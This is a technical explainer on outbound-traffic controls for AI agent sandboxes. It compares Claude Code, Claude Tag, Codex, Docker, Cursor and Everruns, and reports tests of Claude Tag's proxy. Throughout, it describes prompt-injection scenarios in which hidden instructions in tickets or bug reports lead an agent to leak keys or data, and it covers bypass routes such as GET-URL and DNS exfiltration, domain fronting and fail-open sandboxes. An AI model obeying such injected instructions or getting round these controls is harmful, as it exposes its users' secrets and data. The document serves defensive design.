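# Default-deny egress policies for AI agent sandboxes, shared cloud egress addresses and server-side search

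## How outbound traffic from an agent's sandbox is controlled

Egress control limits which outside machines a computer may contact through outbound traffic (egress). AI agents run their commands in a sandbox, a confined environment such as a container or virtual machine. The sandbox usually has a default-deny policy, which blocks all outbound traffic except to destinations on an allowlist. Proxies, firewalls and address filters predate language models, but with agents, a model now composes the commands at run time, partly in response to text written by strangers.

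An agent here is a language model that works toward a goal in a loop. It calls a tool, such as a shell or a search engine, receives the result, and chooses its next call, until it determines that the goal is met. Each result is added to the text the model uses to make its next choice, so anyone who can write into that text can try to steer the agent. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

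### Why the way out matters

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) sets out a threat model for agents on Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines. An attacker needs no account on the cluster and can inject instructions through a log line, a support ticket field or a web page that the agent reads. The paper assumes that once an injection succeeds, the attacker controls every later choice of tool and argument ("we grant the attacker the agent").

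Serious harm from such an attack usually requires an agent that combines three properties: it reads untrusted text, it can reach private data or privileged actions, and it can communicate with the outside or change something there. The programmer Simon Willison popularised this observation, and Meta turned it into a design rule called the "Agents Rule of Two". For example, a coding agent might read a public bug report, work in a private repository that contains access keys, and run shell commands. If the report contains a hidden instruction to send the keys to a stranger's server and the model obeys, only the network rules can stop the keys from getting there. If those rules leave no route out, the agent cannot send the keys, though it can still delete files or write a bad patch.

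Removing outside communication often limits an agent less than removing either of the other two properties. A coding agent can do little if it isn't allowed to read bug reports or access the repository, but many of its tasks require only a few known sites.

A simpler approach is to write the allowlist into the model's instructions. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, tried this with a test assistant that fetches concert information. They gave it a list of permitted URLs, told it to refuse all others, and planted a hostile review in the concert data. Six of seven models never fetched the forbidden address in ten trials, but Llama 3.3 70B fetched it in all ten. The same kind of attack had worked on Llama only six times without the list, so the extra instructions seem to have made it more vulnerable. The evidence is limited because only one model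 failed and the ten trials ran consecutively in a single conversation. Still, an operator cannot tell in advance which combinations of model and wording will fail. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian point out that a network rule can block the request even after an attacker has manipulated the model.

### The path of one request

Suppose a command in the sandbox downloads a file over HTTPS, the web protocol with encryption by TLS (Transport Layer Security). On an ordinary computer the program first asks the Domain Name System (DNS) for the address that belongs to the site's name, then connects to that address. An egress proxy, a program outside the sandbox that receives outbound requests and forwards only permitted ones, changes the order. Anthropic documents the sequence for Claude Code, its coding agent, whose sandbox has no direct route to the network:

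1. The program in the sandbox finds the proxy's location in environment variables such as HTTPS_PROXY and connects to it. It does not need to look up the site itself.
2. It sends the proxy a CONNECT request. According to MDN's *CONNECT request method*, a page in a reference work for web developers, the target in this request consists of a host name or address and a port number, and nothing else.
3. The proxy compares the host name with its lists of allowed and denied domains. For a host on neither list the outcome depends on the settings: Claude Code may ask the user, and under a strict allowlist it refuses.
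4. If the name passes, the proxy looks it up. It refuses the connection when the name leads only to local addresses, such as the user's own machine or the address at which cloud servers fetch their metadata. Otherwise an allowed name could become a way back into the host.
5. The proxy connects to the site and from then on forwards data blindly in both directions. Through this tunnel the program and the site agree on encryption keys.
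6. The encrypted request arrives. The site decrypts the path, the headers and the body, and records a source address that belongs to the proxy's network rather than to the sandbox.

What a rule can enforce depends on what is visible at the point where it applies.

| Point on the path | What is visible there | What a rule there can do |
|---|---|---|
| DNS server | The name in the lookup | Refuse to resolve a name, but not stop a connection straight to an address |
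| Packet filter or simple firewall | Source and destination address, port, protocol | Allow or block addresses and ports |
| Proxy that leaves TLS closed | Host name and port, amount and timing of data | Allow or block host names |
| Proxy that opens TLS | Also the path, method, headers and body | Allow one operation on a site and block another |
| Destination server | The whole request and its source address | Check accounts and keys |

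The host name in step 2 is only what the program in the sandbox declares. Anthropic warns that code there could reach hosts outside the allowlist through "domain fronting", a technique in which the declared name differs from the site that answers. TLS encrypts most of a connection but normally leaves the site's name readable in the handshake, so a filter might compare that name with the declared one. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues) defines an extension that encrypts this name too. When it is used, a firewall can't read the name from passing traffic. The client must still tell a CONNECT proxy its destination, but the proxy can no longer check that destination against the handshake.

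To enforce rules more specific than host names, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic. It terminates the sandbox's TLS connection using its own certificate, which the sandbox must trust, and makes a second connection to the site. Rules can then match paths and methods, as they do in the proxy of *Avalon-M1* (2026). The proxy can also keep secrets out of the sandbox. Claude Code has an experimental setting that gives a command only a placeholder for an access key, and the proxy inserts the real key on requests to approved hosts. However, the proxy then handles every password and document in readable form. Decryption alone also does not filter traffic, and Anthropic notes that its setting adds no content inspection.

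### Four places to enforce a rule

The outbound traffic controls closest to the agent are the agent program's own settings. Claude Code checks each command against its permission rules before running it, mainly by looking at the command's text. A rule that allows a project's test command therefore also allows whatever the test script does.

Operating-system rules apply to the running process and any process it starts, regardless of the command's text. On Linux, Claude Code runs each sandboxed command in a separate network namespace, a private set of network interfaces with no connection to the real network. On macOS, the Seatbelt framework by default blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. Rules at this level are hard to avoid but crude, because the operating system filters traffic by address and port rather than by website.

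An egress proxy can filter traffic by hostname, but programs can bypass it unless something else blocks direct connections. Environment variables tell programs where the proxy is, but most database drivers and the plain ssh client ignore them, and a hostile program could too. In Claude Code's sandbox, these programs can't connect even to allowed hosts, because the operating system blocks connections that bypass the proxy. *Flowsh* (2026), a shell for agents that tracks where information flows, similarly gives the sandbox a socket to the proxy and no external network. Docker's agent sandboxes can send HTTP and HTTPS through a filtering proxy, but Docker blocks raw connections over other protocols.

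The organisation's firewall is the last control on outbound traffic before the internet. It covers every program on every machine, including the parts of an agent that run outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, the built-in web tools and local helper processes run outside the sandbox, and its domain list does not restrict them. But the firewall receives both the developer's browsing and the agent's downloads from the same laptop. Unless something distinguishes the two, its rules have to be loose enough for both.

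Using a corporate proxy can turn off some of Claude Code's own checks. If Claude Code forwards its allowed connections to a corporate proxy, its domain list still applies, but it skips the local-address check in step 4 because the corporate proxy looks up the name. If an organisation instead replaces the built-in proxy with its own, Claude Code's domain lists, approval prompts and local-address check all stop applying to that traffic, so the replacement has to control it alone.

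Egress rules are effective only if the agent cannot change them. Claude Code's sandbox blocks commands from writing to Claude Code's settings files, since a command could otherwise grant itself more access. The network rules also depend on filesystem isolation. An administrator can turn off that isolation and keep the domain allowlist, but a sandboxed command can then write to a shell startup file, which a later process may run outside the sandbox. Administrators can lock settings centrally so that developers, and commands running with a developer's rights, cannot loosen them.

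The agent must also be unable to bypass the control. The Claude Code sandbox, however, is off until someone enables it. If a required component is missing, the program by default fails open, meaning that it runs commands without the sandbox and so allows the traffic. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may also retry it outside, with or without a prompt depending on the mode and the rules. One setting makes the program exit when the sandbox cannot start, and another disables the retry.

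*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) uses the stricter arrangement for Boundary-Bench, its test of coding agents under security policies. Traffic goes through a proxy that the agent cannot reconfigure, every process the agent starts inherits the same restrictions, and a run begins only after probes confirm that each restriction is active.

Boundary-Bench also gives some idea of how such policies affect agents' success rates and running costs. Davidovich and colleagues ran twelve agents on 89 tasks, three times each. Under a policy with a network allowlist, a mostly read-only filesystem and no administrator rights, every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its running cost rose, by 16.0% to 167.3%. Seven tasks required something that the policy forbade.

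The network rules do not account for all of this decline. GPT-5.6 Luna, running in OpenAI's Codex, fell from 71.9% to 56.6% under an intermediate policy that removed administrator rights but left the network open, and to 53.9% under the full policy. Grok 4.5, running in xAI's own coding program, did slightly better under the full policy (74.9%) than under the intermediate one (73.0%). The benchmark did not test an allowlist alone, so its separate effect is unknown.

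### Addresses, blocks and names

Every packet on the internet carries a source address and a destination address. A sandbox's egress rules concern the destination, while the service that receives the packet tries to learn about the sender from the source. The source address often does not belong to the machine that made the request. In network address translation, a router replaces the private addresses of the machines behind it with a public one, and reverses the change when replies come back. Cloudflare, which runs a network in front of other companies' websites, compares IP addresses to postal addresses because very many people can share one. The service therefore cannot tell from a shared source address alone who made the request.

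Rules seldom list addresses one at a time. The usual shorthand is CIDR notation, which Fuller and Li (2006), in *Classless Inter-domain Routing (CIDR)*, define for the 32-bit addresses of IPv4. The number after the slash counts the leading bits that all addresses in the block have in common, and the remaining bits are free. A /21 block therefore contains

2^(32 − 21) = 2^11 = 2,048 addresses.

In the block 160.79.104.0/21, the first 21 bits of the address are fixed. They cover the first two numbers and five bits of the third. The other three bits of the third number can vary, so it ranges from 104 to 111, and the last number can take any of 256 values. The block therefore contains 8 × 256 = 2,048 addresses.

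In April 2026, according to a note titled *Pitfall*, a small engineering team added 160.79.104.0/21, an address block that Anthropic publishes as its own, to a default-deny policy so that the team's software could reach Anthropic's API. The policy looked valid but blocked every call, because the API's host name resolved to Cloudflare addresses outside the block. The team withdrew the change the same day. *Pitfall* treats the block as the location of Anthropic's servers behind Cloudflare. The block may instead be a range from which Anthropic sends traffic, in which case the team had put a source range into a destination rule.

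IP addresses make poor destination rules, even when they are correct at first, because a site can move to another address at any time and can answer at several at once. The 1981 Internet Protocol specification distinguishes names from addresses: "A name indicates what we seek. An address indicates where it is." Content delivery networks, which serve many customers' sites from shared machines, also put many names behind the same address. Cloudflare's *The unintended consequences of blocking IP addresses* (2022) matched about 255 million names to about 16 million addresses. Fewer than ten of these addresses covered 20% of the names, and a hundred covered almost half.

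According to the same article, an Austrian court ordered internet providers in August 2022 to block 11 Cloudflare addresses in order to suppress 14 websites. Thousands of unrelated sites became unreachable for two days. An allowlist has the opposite problem, because an operator who allows one such address so that the agent can reach one site may also let it reach thousands of others.

### A default-deny policy on Kubernetes

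In Podala Narasimha's reference architecture, the parts of the cluster that hold agents and sandboxes start with all traffic blocked in both directions. An agent is then allowed to reach the cluster's DNS service, a gateway that checks its tool calls, and a short list of outside host names. In the worked example, that list contains only the Amazon service that runs the model. The agent has no route to the cluster's control interface. Tool servers behind the gateway hold the necessary credentials and make changes on its behalf. Sandboxes for agent-written code usually get no external access. If a task needs it, a person must approve it and the traffic goes through an inspecting proxy.

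Kubernetes' standard network rules work with addresses, so the example uses Cilium, networking software whose rules also accept host names. Cilium reads the answers to the agent's DNS lookups and allows connections to the addresses returned for allowed hosts. The operator no longer has to track address changes, but Cilium still checks the address when the agent connects, so the agent may be able to reach other sites that share it. A proxy that checks the host name in each CONNECT request is stricter, though it has the weakness of relying on the name the client declares. The example also lets the agent look up any name, which leaves a narrow channel for sending data out through DNS.

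Support for domain-name rules varies among the large cloud providers. Microsoft offers them as a paid add-on to its Kubernetes service and notes that performance may suffer above roughly 1,000 requests per second for each pod (the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers). Google includes them with one of its networking options and limits each name to 50 addresses. Amazon's own network rules do not accept names, so an operator there has to install Cilium or force the traffic through a proxy.

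Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how well the design resists attack, and acknowledges a channel that it cannot close. The agent must reach its model, so any private data in the model's context goes to the model provider by design. For that traffic, the architecture relies on contracts and rules about where data may reside, and on tool servers that keep secrets out of the context.

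## Claude Tag and its three allow layers

Claude Tag is an agent that works in Slack, the workplace messaging service. Anthropic launched it on 23 June 2026 for its Team and Enterprise plans, and it is still in public beta. Someone in a channel writes "@Claude" and a task, such as charting last week's signups or fixing a failing test. Claude does the work in a sandbox on Anthropic's servers and posts the result in the thread. Everyone in the channel shares the same agent, and administrators decide in advance which outside services it can reach from there.

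### From the channel to the outside service

Each Slack thread has its own sandbox. Anthropic releases it when the thread goes quiet and builds a new one when somebody replies. Anthropic's *How agent identity works* describes the route that a request takes out of the sandbox:

1. Claude runs a command that needs an outside service, such as a query to a data warehouse.
2. The request goes to Agent Proxy, the egress proxy between the sandbox and everything else.
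3. Agent Proxy compares the request with the administrators' rules and blocks it if nothing allows it.
4. If the request matches the rule of a connector, Agent Proxy fetches that connector's credential from a separate store and attaches it.
5. The service receives the request under an account that an administrator created for Claude, and the answer returns to the sandbox.

Claude Tag sends requests from an address range it shares with Anthropic's other products, so the receiving service has to use the credential to identify whose agent is calling.

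In a channel, Claude does not normally act under the account of the person who asked, so who can use its access depends on channel membership. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* acknowledges that a member who cannot open a code repository can still ask Claude to read it, if the channel's settings allow Claude to do so. One-to-one direct messages usually run on the user's own Claude account, with that user's connectors instead of the channel's.

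Rotimi Akinyele, vice-president of security and AI engineering at Deriv, examined the sandbox from the inside about a week after the launch. In derivai's *Inside Claude Tag for Slack*, he describes a small Linux virtual machine in which Claude has root (full administrator) rights. Every established connection he saw went to a local proxy, and a gateway behind that proxy checked the traffic against Anthropic's policy. Root rights let the agent change almost anything inside the virtual machine, but they matter less than they would on an ordinary server because the decision about outbound traffic does not depend on the machine's own settings.

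### How Agent Proxy adds a credential

Agent Proxy can add a credential only to a request that it can read, so it decrypts TLS connections. Akinyele found that Anthropic's own certificate authority had issued the certificates for both Anthropic's API and PyPI, the Python package registry. The proxy also refuses connections that use the Encrypted Client Hello extension, which would hide the site's name. Akinyele's log recorded such a refusal for a Google sign-in host. Refusing these connections means the proxy can always check the name, but a tool that uses the extension fails without a clear explanation.

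As with Claude Code's experimental setting, the sandbox holds only a placeholder for the key. For most services, Agent Proxy only has to add a token to the request, but Amazon's cloud services require a signature that the client computes from the request and a secret key. According to Anthropic's *Connect a service that isn't in the list*, Amazon's software in the sandbox first signs the request with placeholder values. (Akinyele found the literal text "proxy-injected" in place of the key's identifier.) Agent Proxy then removes that signature, reads the service and region from the host name, and signs the request again with the stored key. It cannot re-sign requests that sign their payload in chunks, or requests to hosts outside amazonaws.com.

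This design stops the agent from leaking the key, but the agent can still misuse the access the key gives. Agent Proxy attaches the credential to any matching request, whether a colleague's question or a hidden instruction in a support ticket led to it. Administrators can restrict a credential to certain paths and methods, for example to allow GET but not DELETE. These limits control which operations Claude can call but not which records a service returns, so Anthropic recommends a dedicated account with narrow rights in each service.

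The protection also covers only connector credentials. Anthropic notes that if an administrator stores a secret as an environment variable, every session in that environment can read it.

### The union of the three layers

Agent Proxy lets a request through if any one of three allow layers permits it:

- A connector lists the websites to which its credential may go. A matching request leaves with the credential attached.
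- A domain entry names a host that Claude may reach without a credential, such as a documentation site.
- The environment, which is the configuration of the sandbox itself, has a network access level. The default level, Limited, covers common package registries and developer sites, while Full covers every domain. These requests carry no credential either.

Let C, D and E be the sets of hosts that the connectors, the domain entries and the environment allow. Let P be the private network addresses and cloud metadata addresses, which Agent Proxy blocks whatever the rules permit. The hosts that Claude can reach are then

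A = (C ∪ D ∪ E) \ P.

The union sign ∪ means that a host needs to be in only one of C, D and E for Claude to reach it, and "\ P" removes the addresses in P. Deleting a host from one layer's list therefore blocks it only if no other layer contains it.

Suppose a customer-support channel needs two hosts. A connector covers api.tickets.example, the ticket system, and a domain entry covers status.vendor.example, a supplier's status page. With the environment at Limited, Claude can reach these two hosts and the developer sites on Anthropic's list, which we can call R:

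A = {api.tickets.example} ∪ {status.vendor.example} ∪ R.

Claude cannot reach paste.example, a site where anyone can publish text. Now an administrator changes the environment to Full so that Claude can read competitors' websites. E becomes U, the set of all public hosts, and the result is

A = {api.tickets.example} ∪ {status.vendor.example} ∪ U = U.

Both short lists look the same in the settings as before, but they no longer limit where Claude can connect. The ticket system's credential is safe because it still goes only to api.tickets.example, but the customer data Claude fetches with it can leak. A hidden instruction in one ticket could tell Claude to publish the contents of other tickets on paste.example, and the network rules would allow that request. The security company Pluto Security warns administrators that "a permissive environment setting silently widens everything".

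In June, Anthropic's launch documentation described the egress boundary as the connectors' allowed websites and the domain lists. It left out the environment's setting, so an administrator who relied on it could easily have missed the problem. By July, *How agent identity works* listed all three layers.

The union also applies across levels of Slack. Administrators can group connectors and domain entries into named bundles and attach a bundle to all of Slack, one workspace or a single channel. According to Anthropic, a channel gets the bundles from all three levels. Removing a bundle from the channel does not remove anything the channel inherits, so a broad domain entry for all of Slack opens that host to every channel.

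When two bundles cover the same host, however, the channel's rule overrides the workspace's, which overrides the Slack-wide rule. Agent Proxy uses only the winning rule's credential and does not try the next one if the service rejects it. A read-only credential on a channel can therefore replace a more powerful one from the workspace.

### Wildcards, allow-all and protocols

Claude Tag allows a wildcard only at the left end of a host name. The entry `*.example.com` covers subdomains at any depth, but not `example.com` itself. A bare `*` means every host. Domain entries accept it, together with a list of ports, but connectors do not, so an administrator cannot use it to send a key to every site. According to Pluto Security, a bare `*` required an organisation-wide permission in July. Anthropic now documents that administrators enter it in the ordinary domain form.

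New domain entries, including a bare *, permit only the read-only methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS unless an administrator changes this. The default limits what Claude can change at the destination more than what it can send there, because the URL of a GET request can contain data. Private data can therefore still leak through a read-only entry that allows all domains.

Agent Proxy carries only HTTP and HTTPS, so an allowed host is not reachable over SSH or a database's own protocol. Anthropic's *Network requirements* advises putting an HTTP interface in front of such a service. The service must also accept connections from the public internet, because Claude Tag does not support private links into a customer's network. The proxy's instructions inside the sandbox were stricter when Akinyele read them, ruling out WebSocket connections (which keep a two-way channel open) and every port except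 443. The proxy also rejected unencrypted HTTP.

Some traffic does not go through the three layers. Web search runs on Anthropic's servers, outside the sandbox. Git operations and requests to GitHub's API use a separate GitHub proxy, which limits Claude to the repositories that administrators have granted to the channel. Anthropic acknowledges that git may still be able to clone public repositories outside the grant, but the GitHub proxy blocked Akinyele's attempt to clone the public Linux kernel repository.

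### Intersection, deny rules and overrides

A union lets administrators add access without changing one another's lists, but other systems combine their rules differently. The example of the ticket system, the status page and the paste site shows how each method combines one broad setting and two narrow ones.

Everruns, a platform for running agents, uses an intersection. Everruns' *Network Access Control* describes lists at three levels: the harness (the software that runs the agent), the agent and the session. An entry at a lower level counts only if the level above covers it too. Suppose the harness has no list, which means no restriction, while the agent's list contains the ticket system and the session's list contains the status page. The result is

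U ∩ {api.tickets.example} ∩ {status.vendor.example} = ∅.

The broad setting allows both hosts, but each of the two narrow lists blocks the host that the other allows, so the agent can reach neither. To make both reachable, the operator has to put both on the agent's list and let the session inherit it.

An empty allowed list in Everruns normally means "no restriction", so if the software stored an empty intersection in the same form, it would fail open. The documentation does not cover this case. Everruns combines lists of blocked hosts by adding them together, so a session cannot unblock what its harness blocks. The tool that fetches web pages performs the checks, which are sufficient only because the platform's shell has no network programs.

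Docker's sandboxes combine allow rules with deny rules. Docker's *Policies* specifies that a matching deny rule always overrides an allow rule, even a more specific one. Under the preset called Open, which allows everything, the agent could reach all three hosts in the example. An operator could add a deny rule for paste.example, but the agent could still use any other paste site that the operator hadn't listed. The preset called Locked Down avoids this by blocking every destination, including the model provider's API, until the operator allows it.

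Docker's *Manage cloud network policy* describes the same precedence for sandboxes that run on Docker's servers. The reset command for these sandboxes replaces the account's network rules with one that allows every host, so it does not restore a safe default. On a local machine, the equivalent command leads to a prompt for a new preset.

Cursor, a coding tool, lets one level override another for its cloud agents. According to Cursor's *Secrets & Network*, an environment's own setting comes first, then the user's, then the team's default. Suppose the environment allows only the ticket system, the user allows only the status page, and the team allows everything. The agent can then reach the ticket system, along with Cursor's own services and code hosts, which are always reachable. If the environment and the team swap settings, the agent can reach every host. Enterprise administrators can lock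 the team's setting so members cannot override it. Cursor also offers a mode that adds the environment's list to the inherited setting, which again produces a union.

| How the settings combine | Ticket system | Status page | Paste site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | Reachable | Reachable | Reachable |
| Intersection | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Allow-all with a deny rule for the paste site | Reachable | Reachable | Blocked |
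| Override, with the ticket list at the winning level | Reachable | Blocked | Blocked |
| Override, with allow-all at the winning level | Reachable | Reachable | Reachable |

An Everruns operator can single-handedly block a host by restricting any one level. Claude Tag's three layers can only allow hosts, so a security team that wants to keep paste.example blocked has to make sure none of them allows it, and check again whenever someone edits one. Taking the union of the layers suits Claude Tag's bundles, which administrators can combine freely for each channel, but it makes the environment's level the most important setting to review.

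### Pluto Security's test of an unlisted host

In July 2026, Pluto Security tested Claude Tag's default-deny policy in its own Slack workspace. The testers asked Claude to contact a host they controlled, which no allow layer covered. Agent Proxy refused the CONNECT request with status code 403 (Forbidden), so no tunnel to the host opened.

The refusal appeared in the hourly export of network events that Anthropic gives administrators. Pluto Security published the entry, dated 8 July. It lists the host name, a decision of "denied", the reason "policy", and the session the request came from. It also lists the Slack user, channel and thread, so an administrator can trace the request to a conversation. During the same hour, the proxy refused a different user's request to an unrelated host.

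Pluto also checked the receiving host's records. Slack visits any posted link to build a preview, so the testers separated out those visits by source address and by the program that made them. They found no visits from Claude, which matches the log. The result applies to the configuration that Pluto tested, and an organisation whose environment was set to Full would have got a different result.

Pluto then looked for actions that the export missed. When Claude created an issue on GitHub, it did not appear in the export for that hour or for the hours around it. A scheduled task that posted to Slack through MCP left no entry either. According to the export page in the admin console, the export leaves out Git and MCP traffic. Administrators therefore get a detailed record of a blocked download, but no record of a code change or a message that Claude sends through a connected tool.

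Anthropic's instructions for adding an MCP server require a credential for the server's host, so that the call can leave the sandbox with it attached. This suggests that MCP traffic goes through Agent Proxy despite the gap in the log.

Anthropic's *Review what Claude Tag has done* listed the same omissions in July, and added that the export was available only to organisations that had it enabled. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Agent identity in Claude Tag* that every network call made with the agent's credentials is on record. Anthropic may keep fuller records than it shows to customers, but the export is incomplete. Anthropic now calls it "best effort" and warns that a request can go through without leaving an entry. An entry for a denied request is therefore good evidence that the proxy refused it, but a missing entry does not establish whether a request was made or allowed.

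Anthropic advises administrators to check a connected service's own audit log as well to see what Claude did there. Some Enterprise customers can also read session transcripts, which include Claude's tool calls and their results.

### A connection that got through

Shortly before Pluto's test, Akinyele had seen a different result. He asked Claude to connect to his own server. The connection on port 2222 timed out, but on port 443 the server received a connection from an Anthropic address and a TLS Client Hello, the message that opens an encrypted session. He reported this to Anthropic, and also reported that Claude had root access and could see the organisation's configuration files.

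According to Akinyele, Anthropic closed the report because the system was working as designed. Anthropic reportedly reasoned that the virtual machine belongs to the user for the session, and that the boundaries that matter are between the machine and its host and between sessions. This answer addresses isolation but does not explain why the proxy allowed the connection.

The same article also describes a strict allowlist. Akinyele reports that during diagnostics the next day, the proxy answered requests for unlisted hosts with a 403 at the CONNECT stage, as it did for Pluto. His observations therefore conflict with one another as well as with Pluto's.

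The dates do not explain the conflict. Anthropic already promised default deny in its launch documentation, and Akinyele's two observations seem to have been only about a day apart. Anthropic could have changed the proxy between them, but neither Akinyele nor Pluto reports that it did.

Different settings could explain why one connection succeeded while others were refused. With the environment at Full, or with a bare `*` entry for port 443, Agent Proxy would have let the connection through, and Anthropic's answer would make sense. The timeout on port 2222 is also consistent with this, since the proxy did not support that port. The refusals could have come from a session with stricter settings. For example, a direct message would have used Akinyele's own account instead of the channel's configuration. The article does not give the environment's access level, the type of conversation used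 for the first test, or the log entry for the successful connection.

The article's list of allowed hosts does not settle the question, because it may show how the sandbox routed its traffic rather than everything the environment allowed. The list includes private address ranges such as 10.0.0.0/8, which Anthropic says Agent Proxy blocks under any setting. Such ranges commonly appear in lists of destinations that programs should contact without going through a proxy, and Akinyele writes that traffic to the listed hosts bypasses the proxy.

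Akinyele's log does not rule out a fault in the proxy. It covers 420 events over three hours, none marked as allowed. Some events have the reason "no_rule_for_host", which Akinyele interprets as traffic that the proxy passed on because no rule applied. If he is right, the proxy failed open for those hosts. But he also lists that reason among the reasons for denial, and both he and Pluto saw the proxy refuse unlisted hosts.

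It is also unclear whether anything from the sandbox reached Akinyele's server. Agent Proxy makes its own TLS connection to the site, so the Client Hello probably came from Anthropic's gateway, and he does not report receiving an HTTP request or any data. The gateway could have sent the Client Hello by contacting the site before applying its rules. Pluto's test suggests that the proxy does not usually do this, because Pluto's host received no visit from Claude.

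A permissive setting is the most likely explanation because it fits both the union rule and Anthropic's reply. Confirming it would require checking the environment's access level and the log entry from the first test.

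## What OpenAI Codex and GitHub Copilot block by default

OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent both take a programming task, work on a copy of the customer's repository and propose a change. They usually need packages from the internet to build and test the code. OpenAI designed Codex cloud, the version that runs on OpenAI's servers, to install the packages first and then work offline. GitHub lets Copilot's agent stay online behind a firewall with a default allowlist of about 215 destinations.

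### Codex cloud's two phases

A Codex cloud task starts in a container that holds the repository. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, a setup script then installs whatever the project needs. The script has full internet access and can read secrets, such as the password to a private package registry. OpenAI removes the secrets after the script finishes and before the agent starts working in the container. The agent is offline by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

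The order protects against instructions hidden in material the agent reads, such as bug reports and packages' README files. The secrets are gone and the network is off before the agent reads this material. A hidden instruction can still make the agent write bad code, but it can't make the agent steal a registry password or send the source code over the network.

During setup, however, third-party code runs with access to both the network and the secrets. Many package managers let a package run its own script during installation, so a harmful package could send out the secrets before the agent starts and the agent phase's rules take effect. It could also stay in the container and tamper with the agent's work later. OpenAI caches the prepared container for up to 12 hours, and on Business and Enterprise plans everyone with access to the environment shares that cache, so one harmful package can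 affect several people's tasks.

A project can reduce this risk by installing only the exact versions in its lockfile, a record of the packages it has already used. This prevents unexpected updates but doesn't help if a recorded version is harmful. CodeReport Global's *OpenAI Codex Cloud* (2026) includes this option in its sample setup. In *Codex cloud agent unable to install pnpm dependencies*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user turned off installation scripts to get past a network error. That also stops packages from running code during installation, although they can still run it when the project's tests load them.

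Removing the secrets protects only values that the user stored as secrets. Ordinary environment variables remain readable for the whole task, so the agent can read an access key stored as one. A setup script could also copy a secret into a file, such as a package manager's login settings, where the agent might find it.

OpenAI released a new Codex Cloud in autumn 2026 that handles secrets differently. According to CodeReport Global, a program can receive a placeholder for a "network secret", and a proxy substitutes the real value in HTTPS requests to allowed destinations. As with Claude Tag's connectors, a hidden instruction could misuse the secret but not steal it. Previously, OpenAI removed secrets before the agent started, which prevented misuse as well. CodeReport Global does not mention an offline phase for the agent, so the older default of running it offline may no longer apply.

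The new service can also join a customer's private network through Tailscale's software. Many Tailscale customers keep the default rules, which let every machine reach every other, so Codex could reach nearly everything on their networks. Tailscale recommends labelling the Codex machines and writing narrower rules for that label.

### Domains and methods

Users can turn on network access for each environment while the agent works. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists three starting points: an empty allowlist called None, a preset called Common dependencies, and All, which permits every domain. Users can add domains to the first two. CodeReport Global describes similar choices in the new Codex Cloud, called "Package managers" and "Custom domains only".

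The common-dependencies list had 71 entries in May 2026, including the main registries for Python, JavaScript and Rust packages, sources of container images, and the download sites of several Linux distributions. It also included github.com, google.com, microsoft.com and azure.com, which host far more than packages. Willison's *Codex agent internet access* also reported 71 domains when OpenAI first gave Codex internet access in June 2025.

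A separate setting limits the agent to three HTTP methods. GET retrieves a page or file, HEAD retrieves only its headers, and OPTIONS retrieves a list of the methods the server accepts. When the setting is on, the proxy blocks POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE, which programs use to submit, replace, change or remove data. To enforce this limit on HTTPS requests, the proxy must decrypt TLS.

OpenAI illustrates the danger with a bug report that asks Codex to run a command that would send the latest commit to an outside site. The command uses a POST request, so the limit on HTTP methods would block it. Willison considered the limit wise because any of the 71 domains might offer a way to leak data.

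But GET, HEAD and OPTIONS are read-only in what they ask the server to do. They still send the server a web address, and the client chooses what that address contains. When someone searches a documentation site for "timeout", for example, the browser may request this address:

`https://docs.example/search?q=timeout`

The search term reaches the site as part of the URL, and a manipulated agent could put an access key or a few lines of private code in the same place. The server receives the URL even if no page exists there, and the site's owner can usually read it in a log. An access key fits into one request, but a large repository would take many, which makes the theft slower and easier to notice.

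The method limit therefore works best with a short allowlist. If the agent can reach only a company's own package server, any data it puts in a URL goes only to that company. With All selected, a GET request can carry the data to any website.

### How local Codex enforces its rules

On a developer's own computer, Codex uses the operating system to restrict what commands can see and do, through Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux. Network access is off by default, and Codex asks for approval when a command needs it. If macOS cannot enforce the selected policy, Codex does not run the command, whereas Claude Code by default runs commands without its sandbox if the sandbox is unavailable.

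Two settings control network access. The first lets commands use the network, and the second starts a local egress proxy that applies the user's domain rules. If only the first is on, commands can connect directly to any destination. If only the second is on, the network stays off. If both are on, the proxy blocks all outside destinations except those the user adds.

In a domain rule, `example.com` matches only that host, `*.example.com` matches only its subdomains, and `**.example.com` matches both. A bare `*` allows every public host, but deny rules always override allow rules, as they do in Docker's sandboxes.

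Codex also looks up a host's IP address before allowing a request, and blocks the request if the lookup fails or returns a private address. This check is meant to stop DNS rebinding, in which a domain's owner first supplies a harmless public address and then switches to one inside the user's network. OpenAI acknowledges that the check cannot rule this out, because the connection may use a later DNS answer than the one Codex checked. To prevent it, the proxy would have to connect to the same address it approved. OpenAI advises anyone worried about hostile DNS to add controls at a lower level of the network.

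The domain rules cover commands and any programs they start. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, connectors, MCP servers and browser tools have their own controls. Bolin (2026), in *Inside the Codex sandbox*, gives an example of running an MCP server inside the sandbox, but an operator has to set that up because an allowlist for commands does not do it.

Administrators can impose two kinds of settings on local Codex, which OpenAI's *Managed configuration* calls managed defaults and requirements. Users can change a managed default during a session, but Codex restores it at the next start. Users cannot override a requirement, and if one of their settings conflicts with it, Codex switches to a permitted value and notifies them.

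A requirement can list allowed and denied domains for network access. Users can normally add their own allowed domains, but another setting restricts them to the administrator's list. The requirement does not turn on network access if the sandbox keeps it off.

Business and Enterprise administrators can distribute requirements through OpenAI's servers, but Codex starts without them if it finds no valid copy on the computer and then fails to download one. Administrators can avoid depending on the download by also installing the requirements through macOS device management or in a system file.

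*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's own network policy, which allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. The sample configuration allows Microsoft's login host and OpenAI's subdomains, and denies pastebin.com, a text-sharing site. This allowlist is much narrower than the Codex cloud preset, although developers' own machines may already have most of the packages they need.

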